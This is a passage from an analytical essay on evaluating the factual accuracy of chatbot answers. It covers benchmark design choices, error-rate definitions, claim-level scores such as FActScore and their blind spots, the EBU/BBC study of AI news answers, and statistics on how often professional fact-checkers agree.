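An allowlist makes the labels easier to reproduce, but it covers whole sites, including their careless articles. An American version would probably include CBS News and *Fortune*, both of which misreported the 267% figure. The search also excluded PDF files, and annotators couldn't use pages behind a paywall. A government report in PDF form could probably have settled some of the claims labeled "not enough information."

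Niwa and colleagues also tested six language models as fact-checkers on these claims, and the models' scores depended heavily on the form of the evidence. When the models received only the passage the annotators had quoted, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. When they received excerpts from all the candidate pages and had to work out which to rely on, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. GPT-5.1's score fell only from 0.77 to 0.70, while that of Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small Japanese model, fell from 0.69 to 0.46. A benchmark that supplies the right passage would understate the difference between these two models in practice.

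### The date of the verdict

A verdict involves two dates that people rarely separate. One is the reference time, the date as of which the claim must be true. The other is the latest date that evidence may come from.

PolitiFact bases its ratings on when a statement was made and what information was available then. The *Post* considered a fact-check "never really finished" and could revise a rating when new evidence changed its factual basis. Suppose a minister says that unemployment fell last month, and the official figures show a fall, but a year later statisticians revise them to show a rise. PolitiFact would still rate the claim true, while the *Post* could change its rating to false. PolitiFact's rule is fairer to the minister, but someone who asks a chatbot about unemployment that month wants the revised figure.

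Rothermel and colleagues use a cutoff like PolitiFact's, excluding evidence published after the claim, but they do so because later pages may include the fact-check itself. Niwa and colleagues instead set the reference time to the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim names another date. An undated claim about who runs a company, for example, has to be true on the collection day.

The choice matters because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. One is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, and the answer could change within weeks. The models' macro-F1 scores changed by up to 0.06 when they were given the reference time, and the change was statistically significant for three of the six models.

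Labels tied to a fixed date also become outdated. If Apple releases the app after the evidence was collected, a chatbot that correctly mentions it will contradict the gold label. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark will need regular updates. Without a recorded date, it would be hard to know whether the chatbot was wrong or had newer information.

### Four error rates from one set of labels

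The annotators' labels came to 929 supported, 250 refuted, 559 not enough information and 175 unevaluable. These can produce very different error rates.

| Claims counted as errors | Claims in the total | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | All claims | 250 ÷ 1,913 | 13% |
| Refuted | Evaluable claims | 250 ÷ 1,738 | 14% |
| Refuted | Claims the evidence settled | 250 ÷ 1,179 | 21% |
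| Refuted or not enough information | Evaluable claims | 809 ÷ 1,738 | 47% |

The last three rows reflect different assumptions about the 559 claims that the evidence didn't settle. The share of false claims is 14% if all 559 are true, 47% if they are all false, and 21% if they are false about as often as the settled claims. If the other labels are correct, the real share is between 14% and 47%, and the benchmark can't narrow that range.

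The choice can also change which chatbot looks better. Suppose two chatbots each make 100 claims. The first has 80 supported, 15 refuted and 5 unsettled, and the second has 50 supported, 10 refuted and 40 unsettled. If only refuted claims count as errors, the second chatbot does better, with an error rate of 10% against 15%. If unsettled claims also count, it does worse, with 50% against 20%. A benchmark that doesn't count unsettled claims as errors therefore favors a chatbot that makes claims nobody can check.

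Counting unsupported claims as errors is probably safer for users who can't check an answer themselves. But it would be misleading to say that 47% of the claims were false, and a company reporting the figure would need to call them "false or unsupported".

### Claims that answer the question

The annotators also labelled how much each claim mattered to the question. A main claim answers at least part of the question, a supplementary claim adds related information, and an irrelevant claim does neither. For the question about ambulances, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is a main claim, while "treatment at the hospital may incur a fee" is supplementary. Only 25% of the claims were main, and 65% were supplementary.

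In the next test, the six models received each claim with a long extract from the page the annotators had cited. All six judged main claims less accurately.

| Model | All claims | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
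| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

The gap was statistically significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was significantly worse than GPT-5.1 on main claims. This is not visible in the overall figure because supplementary claims are much more common.

The mix of labels was nearly the same in both groups, so it can't explain the gap. The chatbots that wrote the answers were no worse on main claims either, as 22% of the claims that the evidence settled were refuted in each group. The gap may arise because the questions came from rumours, so the main claims tend to concern the points that confuse people, while supplementary claims often state background facts. There were only 85 questions, all on topics popular with Japanese rumour-spreaders, so it is hard to know whether the gap would appear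 elsewhere.

Showing the models the question and the full answer didn't help. It made scores much worse for the four open models, which have at most 12 billion parameters, because they began to accept almost every claim. Given only a claim and the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported. Adding the answer raised this to 93%, despite explicit instructions not to treat the answer as evidence. The results for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less.

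### Whether finer grades carry information

FactCheck.org refuses to use a rating scale because its former director, Brooks Jackson, considers the grades subjective. Ballotpedia quotes his example of a senator who said that a majority of Americans were conservative. In a poll, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly True" and later "Half True". Jackson would have called it false and would have added that conservatives were still the largest group. That seems clearer than either rating, since a reader learns that the claim is wrong and what was right about it.

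Kessler kept the Pinocchios but called the puppet logo "a marketing gimmick". He told the Columbia Journalism Review that choosing between three and four Pinocchios could take hours of debate. Professional fact-checkers also disagree most in the middle of their scales, so fine distinctions between ratings may be mostly noise.

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, tested whether ordinary people could reproduce fact-checkers' verdicts. About 600 paid Americans judged 120 statements that PolitiFact had rated and 60 from an Australian fact-checker. Ten people judged each statement on a three-step scale, ten on a six-step scale and ten on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice of scale made little difference to how closely their average scores matched the experts' verdicts. On all three scales, the averages for neighbouring PolitiFact ratings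 were statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers merged the six ratings into a true half and a false half, the crowd clearly distinguished the two.

This is some evidence against six grades, but part of the clearer result comes from the larger groups, since each original rating had only 20 statements and each merged half had 60. Editors may also be able to distinguish "False" from "Pants on Fire" even if amateurs can't. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness? (2021)* cites earlier work in which a 100-step scale matched expert judgements slightly better than another fine-grained scale.

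A binary label removes disagreements between neighbouring grades, except at the cutoff, where it exaggerates them. Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact's ratings with the *Post*'s by dividing both scales in half. "Half True" and "Three Pinocchios" fell on opposite sides of the cutoff, so they counted as opposite verdicts. Poynter pointed out that no claim in the comparison had been rated entirely true by one outlet and entirely false by the other.

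Benchmark designers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the grades and scoring mistakes by their size. Rothermel and colleagues use the squared difference between a system's score and the gold score. True and false are 2 points apart, so calling a true claim false gives an error of 4, while answering "not enough information" gives an error of 1. Small disagreements therefore have little effect. When people scored 204 of the claims, they matched the benchmark 97.5% of the time with three broad grades and only 69.1% with seven, but the average squared difference was 0.034.

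Which system ranks first can also depend on the scoring method. In tests with web search on claims from early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct grade out of seven 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 61% of the time. But Claude's average squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for Gemini, because Claude's mistakes tended to be smaller.

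## What claim-by-claim scoring leaves out

An answer can mislead its reader without containing a false claim. In mid-2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that, of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024, climate change had intensified 25, or about one in nine. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

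One word in the reply is strictly false, because nobody had analysed all 219 events. If ChatGPT had written "recorded" instead, a grader would have found no errors, but readers would still have concluded that climate change rarely makes disasters worse.

The example comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists rated chatbots' answers about the news. (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters.) The study turned up many faults that a count of false claims can miss. They fall into five groups:

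- **Omission of a decisive fact.** The answer leaves out something that would change the reader's conclusion, such as the number of disasters that researchers investigated.
- **A false impression built from true statements.** The order or combination of the facts suggests something untrue, even if nothing is missing.
- **Wrong or missing attribution.** The answer credits the wrong source, or gives none that a reader could check.
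- **Opinion presented as fact.** The answer repeats somebody's view without saying whose it is.
- **The importance of an error.** A trivial mistake and a dangerous one each add one to the count.

Omissions often create false impressions, which adding the missing fact can correct. ChatGPT's answer about disasters, for example, needs only one more number. But when a false impression comes from telling a story in the wrong order, the story has to be rewritten.

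### How fact-checkers treat these faults

Fact-checkers consider what listeners will take a statement to mean, even when it is literally accurate. PolitiFact marked down President Obama's line about three million new jobs because he seemed to be taking credit for them, whereas a claim-by-claim benchmark would score the sentence as fully accurate. Judgements about implied meaning are hard to make consistently because statistics don't measure how strongly a sentence implies something.

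Newsroom rating scales mention omissions, but a checker has to know more than the text contains to notice one. PolitiFact, for example, needed an economist's help with Warren's claim about electricity bills. For the same reason, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of news previews that mislead by omission, pairs each preview with the full story.

The amount an answer leaves out doesn't reliably show how misleading it is. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies how facts go missing when several AI agents discuss a news story, points out that a missing caveat or piece of counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if many of them survive. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a test of how chatbots describe disputed historical events, omission, softened wording and false balance made up between 71.5% and 86.3% of the non-factual answers, depending on the model.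 Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" is one example of softened wording. People probably were displaced, so a grader that checked only that claim could accept it. The researchers caught such answers by comparing them with a reference account of the core facts.

Attribution errors can appear in the text or beside it. A claim-by-claim grader has a chance of catching a false quotation because it is in the text. Full Fact found such a quotation in 2026 while asking chatbots about claims it was checking. Grok, xAI's chatbot, correctly said that Britain's prime minister had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, but falsely claimed that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass".

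FActScore doesn't check the links beside a text. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited several points to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. If those points were true, they would raise the score like any others. A fact-checker would trace them to their original source, as PolitiFact's reporter did with the 267% figure.

PolitiFact and VeriScore both skip opinions, but a chatbot may omit the attribution that marks a statement as opinion. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history" without saying that this was a politician's view from an interview. If an extractor classifies the statement as opinion, it will skip it. Otherwise, it will pass the statement to a grader, which may find the interview and mark the claim as supported. Neither outcome adds an error to the count, whereas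 a journalist would restore the politician's name.

Claim-by-claim scoring doesn't weigh errors by importance. In May 2025, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, and then that he had died on April 21. That counts as one false claim, the same as a wrong middle name. Fact-checkers deal with importance partly by choosing claims that matter, and in the report on its chatbot trial, Full Fact counted only "major" errors, finding 39 in five months. Niwa and colleagues labeled claims as main or supplementary, which is a partial substitute because the labels record how relevant a claim is to the question. But a wrong dose in a supplementary claim could do more harm than a wrong date in a main one.

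### True facts about different people

Experiments with answers that combine true facts into a false whole go back to Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, averaging 4.6 people per name. They gave language models a name and five Wikipedia passages, which might be about different people, and asked for a biography based only on those passages.

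In a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer, and the death date belongs to another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. Wikipedia supports each fact in the biography individually, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting the text and checking the facts. The annotator first groups the facts that a reader with no prior knowledge would take to be about the same person, then matches each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best. Only that page can support the facts in the group. Hanley's biography forms a single group, so its birth date and death date can't both pass.

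Three freelancers scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. They also counted how many people each biography seemed to describe and how many it actually drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People it seems to describe | People it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

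Llama's error rate rises from about 5% to 22%, and it falls from second place to last. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing people who share a name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

The models are old, and Chiang and Lee chose names that were likely to cause confusion, so the gap would be smaller for most questions. The change in ranking matters more, because people often use benchmarks mainly to compare models. Checking the links wouldn't have helped either, because each half of the account of Hanley's life has a genuine source. Citation recall, a common measure of whether the cited documents support an answer, has the same weakness.

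### True events in the wrong order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) created false stories by changing the order of events. In their example, Mike was violent, Amy left him, and she later went out with John. If the story puts Amy going out with John first, that seems to have provoked Mike's violence, although each event still happened.

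Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into a list of events, a program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new story as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. They varied the difficulty by changing the share of event pairs that were reversed, which was 80% to 90% in the easiest stories and 5% to 15% in the hardest. Two people checked a sample and judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the stories at every difficulty level.

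The researchers then had various graders score the true and false summaries against the original book chapter or script. The numbers below are the percentage chance that a grader scores a random true summary higher than a random false one, so guessing would get 50.

| Grader | Average | Hardest stories |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentence by sentence | 56.63 | 56.30 |
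| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 65.25 | 57.87 |

GPT-4o mini did much better when it read the whole summary than when it checked facts one at a time for FActScore. It was a small model even in 2025, so its 64% on the whole text is a poor guide to how well a current model would do. FActScore's result is harder to blame on the model, because a stronger grader would still be checking a list of events that all took place.

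Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to account for the order of events. It separates events from descriptions and multiplies the share of correct events by a measure of how well their order matches the source. Suppose a story contains eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but 30% of the event pairs are reversed. Its FActScore would be 100%. DoveScore weights the events by 0.8 and the descriptions by 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%. In practice, DoveScore beat GPT-4o mini by only one point, and it did slightly worse on the hardest stories.

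Order is also only one way to connect facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and have no order to get wrong, so neither D-FActScore nor DoveScore would penalize the sentence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) examines how true fragments can lead AI systems themselves to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

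The Hanley biography gives one man the dates of two different men, and the story about Amy puts the outing before the violence. Both contain a false statement that disappears when software splits the text, so a better method could recover it. Obama, by contrast, never said that his policies had created the jobs. Even a grader that puts the facts back together correctly won't find an error in his sentence unless it also judges what the sentence implies.

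### How journalists rated AI answers about the news

The EBU and BBC study shows how often such faults occur in ordinary use. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

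A total of 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- **Accuracy,** including the accuracy of direct quotes.
- **Sourcing,** or whether the cited sources support the answer.
- **Opinion and fact,** or whether the answer keeps them apart.
- **Editorialisation,** meaning value judgements that the assistant adds and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
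- **Context,** or whether a non-expert would have enough information and perspectives to understand the issue.

For each criterion, the journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. The figure was 31% for sourcing, 20% for accuracy, 14% for context, and 6% each for opinion and editorialisation (the editorialisation figure covers only answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content). Some answers had more than one kind of issue, so these shares don't add up to 45%. The 45% includes the 20% with a significant accuracy issue. The remaining 25% of answers, more than half of those with a significant issue, failed only on sourcing, context or the handling of opinion.

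The assistants also rank differently on different criteria. The accuracy column below leaves out the separate question about quotes.

| Significant issues | Accuracy | Sourcing | Context | Any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, but a benchmark that measured only factual errors would have ranked it first because it had the fewest significant inaccuracies.

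Part of Gemini's poor result may come from the study's design. Any answer without a direct link was automatically counted as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. In 54% of them, Gemini also made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, often with phrases like "according to" the broadcaster. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting may have prompted this. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%.

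The raters also had a stake in the results. They worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and the study calls for publishers to have more control over that use. This may have made them stricter about misattribution than an ordinary reader would be. However, each broadcaster's project team checked whether there was clear evidence for every significant issue, and most of the examples are hard to dispute.

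The results are also old, since ChatGPT was still running GPT-4o. The BBC had done a similar study six months earlier, and in its results the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Context problems fell from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact from 12% to 3%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still repeating the 2025 figures in July.

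### Precision and recall

Copilot had the most trouble with context, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because its answers were the shortest. The same brevity can raise a factuality score. Most long-answer benchmarks measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. A chatbot that writes one safe sentence can have perfect precision, because precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

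Recall measures how much of what belongs in the answer is actually there. The difficulty is that nobody can list everything that belongs in an answer to an open question. A common workaround is to choose a number, K, of supported facts that a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach, which combines three formulas:

precision = supported facts ÷ (supported + unsupported facts)

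recall@K = supported facts ÷ K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either one is low. Suppose K is 50. An answer with five facts, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, so its F1 is 18%. A longer answer with 40 supported facts and four unsupported ones has a precision of 91% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is much higher, at 85%.

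*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticizes K as "semi-arbitrary". VeriScore, for instance, sets K to the median number of claims its extractor finds per answer in a dataset, so an unusually long answer could have a recall above 100%. The 2025 paper instead reports the number of supported facts, and assesses helpfulness separately so that a model can't do well by adding true but irrelevant material.

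Neither number shows which facts are missing. The Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the sunken superyacht *Bayesian*. Copilot didn't mention that a diver had died during the preparations, considerably delaying the work. An answer with fifty other true facts about the yacht would score 100% on recall@50 and still omit the death.

To detect a particular omission, researchers need a list of the facts that a complete answer should contain. VeriFact, one such system, works out the missing facts from the question and the chatbot's answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that a question often doesn't specify everything relevant, and takes the list from outside sources instead. It also weights the facts by relevance and salience. Suppose the list for the *Bayesian* has five facts and an answer covers all except the diver's death. Its unweighted recall is 80%. If the death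 has a weight of six and the other facts have a weight of one each, the answer's weighted recall is 40%.

Weighted recall accounts for omissions and, to some extent, importance, but it still treats an answer as a list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which introduces the completeness benchmark GAMUT, criticizes both precision and recall for this, because a list of separate checks can't show whether an answer orders and groups its facts properly. For example, a reordered story from MontageLie would have perfect precision and recall.

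Someone also has to make the editorial judgement that the diver's death deserves a weight of six. The benchmark's designers can at least make that judgement once, publish it, and apply it equally to every chatbot, whereas the EBU and BBC's raters had to make a new judgement for each answer.

### Whether narrow measures are more repeatable

Benchmark designers can reasonably reply that a narrow question such as "Does Wikipedia support this fact?" should get the same answer from different people, while the answer to "Does this answer give enough context?" depends on who is asked. A measure that changes with the rater can't show whether one chatbot is better than another.

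The EBU and BBC published the highest and lowest results from any broadcaster, which allow a rough test of whether journalists judge accuracy more consistently than context. Significant accuracy issues ranged from 8% of answers to 40%, and significant context issues from 4% to 24%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone would probably produce a narrower range for accuracy, about 13% to 27%. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, because the broadcasters rated different answers in different languages. Still, these results show no sign that journalists judge accuracy more consistently.

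The journalists were not using a narrow measure of accuracy, because they had to decide whether a mistake could materially mislead someone. A benchmark designer could fairly object to this, but counting claims also introduces variation, because extractors differ widely in how many claims they find in the same text.

A repeatable measure is also of little use if it misses the fault. Zheng and colleagues ran their graders with the randomness switched off, so repeating the test with the same model should give the same FActScore results, including the same failure to distinguish true stories from false ones.

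People can make some judgements about a reader's impression consistently if the question is specific enough. Chiang and Lee asked annotators how many people a biography seemed to describe, and the annotators largely agreed. GPT-3.5's average answers were within 0.1 of theirs for every model, and its answers for individual biographies had a correlation of at least 0.8 with theirs. The correlation was 0.75 for D-FActScore as a whole, which also depends on checking each fact, so GPT-3.5 matched the annotators better on the reader's impression than on the full score. But Chiang and Lee could ask such a specific question only because they already knew what kind of false impression to look for.

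## How often professional fact-checkers agree

Studies of how often professional fact-checkers agree report figures from about 50% to nearly 100%. Most of this range comes from differences in the researchers' methods. Some treated "False" and "Mostly False" as the same verdict, while others didn't. Some compared claims that weren't quite identical, and one group used a list of statements that an outlet had already judged false or misleading.

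If professional fact-checkers often reach different verdicts on the same claim, an AI benchmark that uses one of those verdicts as its gold label will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who nearly always use the same label will often agree by luck. Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims, and each calls 90 of them false and 10 true:

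| | Second checker says false | Second checker says true |
|---|---|---|
| First checker says false | 80 | 10 |
| First checker says true | 10 | 0 |

The two fact-checkers agreed on 80% of the claims, slightly less than would be expected by chance. Whenever one called a claim true, the other called it false. If each had picked 10 of the 100 claims at random to call true, both would have said "false" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "true" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 82%.

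Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two fact-checkers agreed 80% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was 82%, so their kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. If each had called half the claims false, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

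Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can handle missing ratings, and researchers can set it to treat a one-step difference on a scale as less serious than a four-step difference. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers judged whether each of 513 PolitiFact checks had a counterpart in a *Washington Post* database. They agreed on 92.8%, but alpha was only about 0.80 because the answer was "yes" for roughly three quarters of the checks, so they would often have agreed by chance.

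Correcting for chance can also be misleading when a sample contains few true claims. If two fact-checkers each call 98 of 100 claims false and agree on 96 of the 100, kappa is slightly below zero. They may be excellent fact-checkers, but the sample has too few true claims to test whether they can recognise one.

Agreement by chance is a problem in studies of fact-checking because the outlets mostly publish verdicts on false claims. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that PolitiFact rated a claim "True" or "Mostly True" in only 11% of its articles, and Snopes in 29%. Two outlets that assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would still agree 67% of the time on whether a claim was at least mostly true.

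### Comparing verdicts that outlets have published

Most researchers collect published fact-checks and look for claims that more than one outlet has rated, although outlets rarely check the same claim.

Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, compared fact-checkers' verdicts on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns and found that the outlets agreed almost completely. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 150 claims from those advertisements that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* had checked. The outlets agreed on 95% to 100% of the claims, depending on the year and the combination of outlets, with roughly three disagreements in total. All three outlets had checked 23 of the claims and agreed on every one.

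Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, explaining to Poynter that earlier work had found little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the *Post*'s. FactCheck.org doesn't give ratings, so a finer comparison would have required someone to invent ratings for it.

The choice was reasonable, but the results show only that the outlets agreed about which claims were wrong, not about how wrong they were. High agreement is also easy to reach if the outlets mostly check advertisements that look dubious. For example, if each outlet found 95% of the claims inaccurate, chance agreement would be above 90%.

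In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) kept the grades and found much less agreement. Two people searched PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s checks of statements by the 2016 presidential candidates and found 77 statements that both outlets had rated. The ratings were identical for 49 statements (64%), similar for 22 (29%), and further apart for six. The outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less often on statements in the "Half True" and "Mostly False" range. Lim suggests that politicians sometimes word these statements ambiguously on purpose.

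A 2017 draft of the paper attracted more attention than the published version and had different numbers. It used 71 shared statements and reported a kappa of 0.52. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), called this "much lower than what is acceptable for social scientific coding". The published kappa is apparently 0.47, a figure later researchers cite for what is probably Lim's comparison. Standard Cohen's kappa gives no credit for near misses, so a disagreement between "False" and "Mostly False" counts as much as one between "False" and "True".

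In this draft, Lim also cut both scales in half and reported "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter counted 15 such cases, and in seven of them the two ratings were adjacent, on either side of the cut. The other eight must have been two or three steps apart on Lim's five-step scale, so the cut doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) examined what PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Post* had concluded about three disputed subjects: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt will lead to. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed racism.

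This is compatible with Amazeen's result, because two outlets can agree on whether an advertisement misquotes a budget figure and still disagree about what a large debt does to an economy. A reporter can check the figure against a published document, but a judgment about the debt's effects depends on a forecast and on which economists the reporter consults.

### One contradiction in 749 matches

Lee and colleagues compared many more claims by using software to find matches. They downloaded 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their program scored the similarity of two claims by how many distinctive words they shared, and counted a pair as a match if the score reached 0.5. It found 749 matches for Snopes's claims. The two outlets gave the same rating in 521 of these cases (69.6%).

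The researchers then read the 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a more specific label, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| Snopes said "Unproven" and PolitiFact said "False" at another time | 13 |
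| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Fact-checkers could appear to disagree seriously when the program wrongly matched two different claims. For example, Snopes rated "True" the claim that five people died in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and PolitiFact rated "False" the claim that only one person died that day. These verdicts are compatible, but the program treated the two claims as one.

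Timing affected how fact-checkers rated a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Snopes rated it "Unproven" on April 9, 2021, and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later.

The only contradiction concerned a column by the politician Ben Carson, who had written that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it "Mostly False".

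The researchers found only one contradiction in 749 pairs, but they didn't count 59 cases in which they judged that the fact-checkers had focused on different things. One of these cases was a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it "False" because their salaries hadn't changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budget for their offices had gone up. The outlets agreed about the facts but disagreed about how much the office budget should count, and choosing a rating consists largely of decisions like that. If the 59 cases count as disagreements, the total rises to 60 of the 692 pairs that remain after removing 57 false matches, or about 9%.

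Lee and colleagues also looked for false matches only among the 228 pairs with different ratings. They found 57, exactly a quarter. Some of the 521 pairs with the same rating were probably false matches too, since two unrelated rumours can both be false. When the researchers tested the program on Lim's hand-matched claims, about a quarter of the matches it found were wrong. If a quarter of the agreeing pairs were also false matches, removing all the false matches would leave the agreement rate at about 70%, whereas removing only the 57 raises it to 75%.

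When the researchers combined "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", agreement rose only from 69.6% to 74.2%, probably because PolitiFact has no equivalent for labels such as "Miscaptioned".

### A database of false statements

During Donald Trump's first term, the *Post*'s fact-checkers tried to record every false or misleading statement he made, and counted 30,573. Markowitz and colleagues compared this database with PolitiFact's ratings of Trump from the same period.

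For the 109 statements with both a Pinocchio rating and a PolitiFact rating, the correlation between the two was 0.45, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. The outlets agreed almost completely on statements PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", but those it had rated "Half True" were scattered almost at random across the Pinocchio scale. Most differences were one step, and only six were two.

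One of the larger differences was over Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because Trump had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State after a plan to build a golf course there failed.

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the outlets disagree about how false a statement is but almost never about whether it is false. Their main comparison can't support the second claim, because it excluded any statement that one outlet considered true and the other false. The database contained only statements with two to four Pinocchios, and the researchers matched them only with statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse. Sorting the verdicts into "true" and "false or misleading" therefore guarantees 100% agreement. Kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement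 is also 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The researchers acknowledge this limit and tried to get around it by searching the *Post*'s database for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True". They found only one. Since the *Post* was trying to record every false statement, the absence of the other 63 is some evidence that its staff didn't consider them false. However, the search could have missed a few because it looked only for the same wording, and outlets sometimes transcribe speeches differently. The main comparison allowed for this by also using dates and topics.

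They also randomly selected 100 PolitiFact checks across all six ratings and looked for the same claims at Snopes and FactCheck.org. Snopes had covered eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of them was true. But PolitiFact had rated only three of those statements "True" or "Mostly True". FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim once it appears to be true, so it would rarely publish a finding that PolitiFact had wrongly called something false.

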